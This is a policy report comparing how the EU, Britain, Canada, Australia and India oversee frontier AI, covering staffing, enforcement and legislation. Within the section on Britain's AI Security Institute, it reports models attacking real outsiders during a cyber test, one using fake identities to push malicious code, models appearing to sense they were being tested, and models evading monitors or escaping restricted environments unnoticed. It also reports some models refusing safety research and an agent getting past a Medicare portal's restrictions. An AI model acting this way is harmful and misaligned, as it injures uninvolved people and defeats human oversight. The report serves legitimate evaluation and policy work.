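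Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. The Commission has told companies that they can expect more requests for information if they don't sign, which gives them a practical reason to join.

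The negotiations weakened the code in some respects. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the third draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also write their own safety frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The White House accord has the same weakness, but the AI Office can demand the evidence behind a company's decision and fine the company for misleading the office.

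Developers were less forthcoming before the office had that power. In March 2026 one of its officials said that some smaller developers had shared information but larger ones were hesitant, even about the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is modest evidence that cooperation alone did not get the office the information it needed.

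### Too few people to check the models

In 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had reached that number by June 2026, with over 40 people in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

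Those teams are large compared with most governments' teams, but small for the task. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, by the end of 2028 there would be between three and eight models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold for each person on a 38-person safety team. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then, so the office could reasonably ignore most of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models.

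Hiring plans won't close the gap soon. The Commission wanted 53 posts for the additional supervision of AI systems it proposed in 2025. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff, and the other 38 depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Because the Commission requested the posts for new work, they may add few people to examine frontier models. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Christoph. The office can also buy expertise, and a recent call for tenders included work on evaluating AI agents.

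### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

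Most of the companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked a smaller group, including developers of the most advanced models, how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying.

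The requests soon became more specific. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models attacked three organisations during tests. The office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

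On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the office had therefore not gone beyond the first of its three steps with either company, and the Commission had imposed no fine for breaching the rules on models.

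A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers accidents that happen before a model is released. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, but its article on systemic risk requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's "development". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the EU has the same gap that an American licence for releases would leave, and the office could make little use of its strongest powers in the cases that have worried people most.

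Any fine could also be years away. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces itself. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It seems to expect long cases against AI companies too. Under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

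Part of the delay comes from protections for the accused company. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine. It covers the choice of independent experts, the company's access to the file and its right to answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable published procedure to rely on when American officials made them withdraw or restrict models in the summer of 2026. But the American interventions took effect within days or weeks, while the AI Office has yet to order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because the office had no enforcement powers until August, but it shows that a regulator's formal strength is a poor guide to how quickly it will act.

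### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before those powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
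| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change model developers' duties or the date when the office's powers over them begin. But it made the office the only supervisor of systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, and of AI within very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The Commission estimated that national authorities would together need 117 full-time staff for this work, while the AI Office would need 53. The estimate comes from the body that wanted the powers, but one team would plausibly need fewer people than 27 teams checking the same products.

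Much of the pressure for a delay came from European industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which a Commission spokesman ruled out. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause, and in September Mario Draghi, author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, said the EU should pause the next stage of high-risk rules. American technology companies and the Trump administration wanted looser digital rules more generally. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, over the objections of more than a hundred civil society groups. It is not clear whose pressure mattered most. The Commission itself said it acted because its 2025 consultations had revealed practical problems.

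### A premature regulator, or one that learns?

Critics see the Omnibus as proof that the EU created regulators before their rules were ready. The high-risk duties were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which translate broad legal requirements into technical ones. In 2023 the Commission asked committees of experts, many of them from industry, to write these standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The Commission later conceded that the Act's timeline "did not match the time required" to implement it.

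Official guidance was late too. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but they were still listed as a draft in its press release of 30 July. It published material on the transparency rules on 20 July, 13 days before the rules began to apply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

The Act's defenders answer that this is how a regulator should learn. Legislators found a deadline unrealistic and changed it by a public vote before the rules took effect. The amendment came less than two years after the Act entered into force, which is quick compared with the US federal regulations that Deloitte surveyed. The Commission also points out that the Act applies in stages, which lets officials use lessons from one stage in the next.

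The critics have the better argument about high-risk systems. The postponement became law six days before the original deadline, so until late in the process a cautious maker of hiring software had to prepare for two possible dates. Tying the duties to the completion of the standards would have avoided this. The Commission proposed doing so in 2025, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates, and those dates now apply.

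The criticism is weaker against the AI Office itself. The office did not write the missing standards, and the code of practice let the rules on models take effect on time without those standards. If the EU had waited for every standard before hiring anyone, the office would have had no staff to question OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

The defenders have mostly shown that the EU can relax its rules. A regulator that learns should also tighten them when a danger turns out to be worse than legislators expected. The new ban on sexual images did this, but the harm was obvious and few people defended the images. Tightening the rules would be harder if the Commission found that the Act did not cover accidents during research, because closing that gap would mean placing new duties on powerful companies, probably against American objections.

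### Has the Act held back European AI?

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Critics of the Act often cite this gap. But the Act entered into force only in August of that year and placed no duties on model developers until August 2025, so it could have affected the 2024 figures only by discouraging investors and developers in advance. Draghi's report gave several older reasons for Europe's weakness in technology, including a shortage of capital for growing companies and national rules that still divide the market.

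Delayed products are better evidence that EU law has drawbacks, though they mostly reflect laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Apple withheld AI features from European customers and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its AI assistant that year after a privacy regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts.

Research on the GDPR gives firmer grounds for concern. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third of them disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, so their disappearance may have done some good. Still, the study gives reason to expect that the AI Act will discourage some products, especially from small companies.

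How many is unknown. The high-risk duties, which are likely to affect the widest range of European companies, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, they affect companies through lawyers' fees, preparation and projects that never start, and the last of these is very hard to measure. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Adoption has therefore not collapsed, but it might have grown faster without the Act.

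Both sides can cite Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. It asked for the pause, which suggests it expected the Act to be costly. But it also signed the code of practice, and in September 2025, a month after its duties under the Act began, it raised €1.7 billion from investors.

Supporters of strict enforcement also make an untested claim. According to Uuk, several nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued in a November 2026 open letter that full enforcement would benefit European companies. It might, because the heaviest duties fall mainly on American developers. But European companies also build their products on American models and would lose out if developers released those models late in Europe. Researchers could start to measure that effect by comparing release dates in Europe and elsewhere before and after August 2026.

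## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain hired more than a hundred specialists for its AI Security Institute to examine frontier models, but gave them no legal power over the companies that build them. It left the rest of AI regulation to existing agencies. The EU, by contrast, gave its AI Office strong powers and then struggled to staff it.

### Existing regulators and five principles

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers planned for existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, without a new AI law or a new regulator. The principles were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision and have it corrected.

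Ministers gave two main reasons. The first was that existing regulators knew their own sectors, so they could judge what a principle such as fairness required in a bank or a hospital. The second was that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought this line summed up the white paper (*Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use*, 2023).

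The principles had no legal force. The government expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but it lost power in July 2024 without doing so.

The plan relied on regulators having enough staff and powers, which many lacked. In February 2024 the government offered them a total of £10 million to improve their AI skills. Three months later, a House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already had about 60 AI specialists. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would handle discrimination by algorithms, had told ministers that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016.

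Gaps in the law were harder to fix than staff shortages. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found in 2023 that no regulator fully covered AI in recruitment, education or policing. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating the social network X, where people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women. Ofcom could investigate X under online safety law, but said it could not use that law to investigate images made with the separate Grok service. The government responded with measures against that particular abuse. Ministers can extend existing law in this way, one harm at a time, but Schwab and colleagues found that no British provision on general-purpose AI places a duty on a model's developer.

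### The postponed bill

Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. That July, the new government repeated the aim but published no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Early in 2025 the government delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and was at least a year away. Ministers had introduced neither bill by early December 2026.

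Pressure to legislate grew that autumn, as AI agents made by American companies attacked government websites in several countries. A government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

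Narayan also told Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Copyright law is also a poor substitute for safety rules, since it does not address how a model behaves and has little effect on models that companies train abroad.

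The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement before Britain introduces a domestic AI law. The government hopes to use Britain's G-20 presidency in 2027 to establish common standards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreement could take a long time, given the American campaign at the G-20 in 2026.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He told the BBC that the United States and China dominate AI development, so a British law could restrict access to foreign technology (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said this after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something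 any one country could pass’*, 2026).

Reynolds's worry is reasonable, since Apple and Meta held products back from the EU, a much larger market than Britain. But the risk depends on what the law would require. The leading developers already let the British institute test many of their models, so a law that required only this would add little to what they already do. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell in the EU, where the AI Act requires considerably more. A licensing law would be riskier.

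The government's legislative plans are also hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said. In mid-October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Perhaps ministers want a power for emergencies and object only to routine compulsory testing. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will be able to compel frontier developers to accept inspection and testing without having passed an AI bill or created an AI regulator.

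### Money, staff and access

The institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that governments should understand the technology before they wrote laws for it, and the institute was meant to help them do so. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on security threats and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own.

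AISI has put its budget at £66 million a year, roughly eight times what Congress allowed its American counterpart in 2024. According to its progress reports, it had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that it had more than a hundred by October 2026. The EU's AI safety unit has about 40.

Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted AISI's technical staff, so the institute adds a technical allowance to the standard salary. In its 2025 job advertisements, the allowance made up more than half of the top package of £145,000. Frontier developers pay far more, but AISI has still recruited people who worked for them, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

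AISI gets access to models through agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These agreements can give its testers much more access than customers have. Testers see some models before release, and they can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which lets them measure what a model can do. For some studies, they also read a model's full written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem.

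### What the institute has found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The best models could complete half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require a decade of experience. In 2026 it found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

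*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, though some models often refused to do the research.

AISI's most widely reported finding came from an accident in one of its own tests. In July 2026 its staff gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access and the usual filters turned off. In ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting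 harm.

The institute admitted several mistakes. It had left internet access on by default in its cyber tests as models became more capable, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The misconduct began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI then investigated whether the behaviour was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faced a difficult cybersecurity task and could attack an uninvolved outsider. They tested eight models in these scenarios, none of which connected to the real internet.

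| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The team also replayed the original incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to show that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

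Anthropic's later models did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute this to better training, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89 percent of runs, the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting.

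In December AISI reported that models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed up a forecast the institute had made in May and found that some conditions for good monitoring were weakening faster than they had expected. One such condition is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, which overseers can then read. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

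Another experiment measured how often a model could leave a restricted computing environment without alerting an automated monitor that saw only its actions. In the least protected of the simulated environments, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, it got out unnoticed in

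0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16,

or about one run in six, and this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, above all when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own models, which makes the finding more credible.

### What the findings changed

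AISI's tests have had their clearest effect on safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that joint work with the British and American institutes had led it to restructure some of its protections. According to the trends report, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. AISI still defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. The companies had their own reasons to improve, so AISI can take only part of the credit for the progress.

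Releases that AISI changed are much harder to find, and no developer has publicly attributed a delay or withdrawal to its results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before the public release, the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI still released it. That may have been reasonable, since the public version has filters that AISI had switched off, but AISI could not have required OpenAI to show that the filters were enough. Private warnings may have delayed other models without anyone outside knowing, but the only government officials known to have held back frontier models in 2026 were American.

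AISI now has to justify internet access for each test and is introducing live monitoring. By August it had searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar misconduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI published its mistakes a week after discovering them, which gave other testers a chance to avoid the same ones.

### Can a tester without powers stay independent?

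Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies will share more with a partner than with an enforcer. The July investigation supports this argument. Where a company facing a possible fine would have sent lawyers, Anthropic exchanged findings with AISI, and a few researchers on each side read the complete records.

AISI has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while cooperating with it. The two published separate reports on the same day, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that they differ on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement. An institute captured by the company would probably have accepted its more flattering explanation.

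But the institute relies on permission, so companies decide what to share with it and when. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models than before (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

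Access is also incomplete. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training that rewards finishing a task had contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they did not have the information about its training that they needed to check. In the December study, AISI identified one model only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose its developer. DERWENT got out unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. That result is useful to researchers but of little help to a customer choosing a model.

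The greatest threat to AISI's access so far has come from the White House, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from the institute. AISI had no legal right to insist on access. Access did not end permanently, since the December study covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. A British law might not have helped much, because an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own.

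A legal right to information would help more in ordinary cases, where a developer is slow or selective in sharing it. It need not replace cooperation. Tax inspectors, for example, can demand records but usually receive them without a dispute. However, companies might then hand over only what the law required, and the law could be out of date within months.

In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. This is a good argument for hiring experts, but Parliament also gave the four inspectors the right to enter a mill without its owner's permission. AISI's hundred specialists have no such right over AI developers.

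## Canada, Australia, India and China

As of early December 2026, Canada, Australia, India and China had no dedicated AI agency in operation. Canada's government wrote a bill that would have given a minister the inspection powers Britain's institute lacks, but Parliament never passed it. Australian ministers decided against a new regulator in December 2025, then announced one in November 2026. India chose a group to coordinate its ministries. China gave AI oversight to its internet regulator, which decides which chatbots the public may use.

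### Canada's commissioner inside the ministry

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for companies. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It would have let the innovation minister demand records, order an audit, and make a company stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. It would also have made it an offence to use or release a system likely to cause serious harm, according to *Federal government proposes new law*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. The highest fine would have been C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

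An AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's department, would have helped the minister enforce all this, with only the powers the minister chose to delegate. That department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. One witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the minister would have "competing roles" as champion and enforcer. The witness wanted Parliament to appoint the commissioner, the public to have a right to complain, and the commissioner to be able to audit a company before anything had gone wrong. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* also called for a separate tribunal to impose the penalties.

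The critics were asking for an arrangement Canada already uses for its privacy commissioner, who answers to Parliament. A regulator inside an executive department can be effective, and the EU put its AI Office inside the Commission. But AIDA would have concentrated more discretion than the EU's law does. One minister would have decided whether to investigate and how much power AIDA's commissioner had, and the cabinet would have decided which systems the law covered.

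The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years after the bill passed. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, called the bill "unintelligible" and an "affront to Parliamentary sovereignty", and predicted a "bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic, also wanted the definition in the act itself, but unlike Sookman it asked for a stronger, independent regulator.

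The pacing problem gives some reason to leave definitions to regulations, which a cabinet can change quickly. But AIDA left so much undefined that companies could not tell whether the law would apply to them, and members of Parliament did not know what they were voting for.

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee in September 2023 that he would consider amendments. Two days later the committee passed a motion to obtain the draft amendments, according to a letter from ISED (2023). The amendments listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models. They left the commissioner in the minister's department. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* still listed the lack of an independent commissioner among the concerns of the Assembly of First Nations, which represents Indigenous communities.

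Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. All unfinished government bills lapsed, so the proposed AI regulator failed without Parliament ever voting it down. The political crisis was unrelated to the bill, which was still unfinished after two and a half years of argument over its loose drafting and its link to a contested privacy law. The lapse also ended a proposal, in another part of the bill, to let the privacy commissioner issue binding orders to companies.

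The government had already introduced softer measures, publishing a voluntary code for developers of generative AI in September 2023 and opening the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million over five years, in November 2024. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025. The following month, Solomon said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would focus on AI's economic benefits. The institute does testing and has no power over developers. Canada therefore avoided the conflict of interest that AIDA's critics feared by giving up the powers that would have created it.

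### Australia's two reversals

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Its discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, called the country's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* lists the government's three options for imposing the guardrails: amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that adapts them all, or pass an Australian AI Act.

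The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, argued against all three in August 2025. It wanted ministers to pause the guardrails until the gaps in existing law had been identified, and to use AI-specific rules only as a last resort, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025).

Ministers largely agreed. On 2 December 2025 they published a National AI Plan without the guardrails or a regulator. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, gives the official reasons: most Australian laws apply whatever technology a company uses, and regulators know their own sectors. A Treasury review had also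 found that consumers have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. The ministers promised to intervene if this approach proved inadequate.

Australia's new AI Safety Institute, inside the industry department, would test models, advise regulators and collect their reports of gaps in the law. Ministers gave it A$29.9 million (MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025), less than a quarter of what Britain's institute spends in a year. In March 2026 it was still recruiting, and the government had scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, 2026).

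On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and took information that was not public at the time. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It told the government in mid-September by writing to a general email address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

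OpenAI was not obliged to write. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is also unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The Productivity Commission had wanted officials to look for this kind of gap before they wrote new rules, and they found this one because a company eventually told them.

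The breach did not start the government's change of mind. On 15 July, two months before OpenAI's email, Albanese announced mandatory standards for large data centres and a new Office of AI to coordinate policy. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes a governing party split between members who wanted light rules and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies and members who wanted to confine the technology. Albanese was trying to settle that dispute before a party conference. His July plans mostly concerned the effects of data centres, and the breach turned attention to the models.

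On 10 November he announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government quickly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation;
- publish and keep to a safety framework;
- adapt as the standards change.

The AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and has not said how large the penalties would be. Australia had accepted the Carolina Principles ten weeks before the announcement. The Principles do not forbid such a body, but the announcement shows that the American campaign did little to restrain a close ally once that ally had an incident of its own.

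A reporting duty is the best-supported part of the plan, but it would have solved less than half of the problem in June. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover what its agent had done, then roughly two to six more weeks to tell anyone. California's 15-day limit for incident reports starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a similar Australian rule would have produced a report in August at the earliest. Faster discovery depends on the duty to maintain security controls, which is much harder to write and to check.

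Two recommendations from the government's review of the breach may also conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one would protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use reports of cyberattacks. The other would make it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. A company that fears prosecution will consult its lawyers before reporting a near miss. Parliament could reconcile the two by barring prosecutors from using promptly filed reports as evidence, but it would then have to decide how much immunity to give a company that reports its own serious failure.

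The regulator will also need staff and bargaining power. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for staff who can test models and investigate accidents. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. She wants companies to train models in Australia and called copyright law the main obstacle, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. The British business secretary similarly warned that small markets cannot dictate terms to American developers. Australia still has some leverage, because OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney and the standards will apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country.

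### India's coordinating group

India briefly tried pre-approval. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering the public AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Entrepreneurs and investors protested, the minister said that start-ups were exempt, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the demand with a request to label such models. The advisory set out no application procedure and no tests for a model to pass, so the episode is better evidence about improvised rules than about licensing. It still made proposals for an approval agency harder to defend.

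Meanwhile, the ministry was working on a more considered policy. An advisory group's subcommittee wrote a draft, the ministry received more than 2,500 submissions on it, and a new committee of officials, academics and industry representatives wrote the final text, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired that committee.

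The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released that November, compare AI to nuclear energy and electricity as a technology that can do great good or harm. The committee thought existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks. It recommended reviewing those laws for gaps and amending them where necessary. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which means that, other things being equal, the government should prefer responsible innovation to caution.

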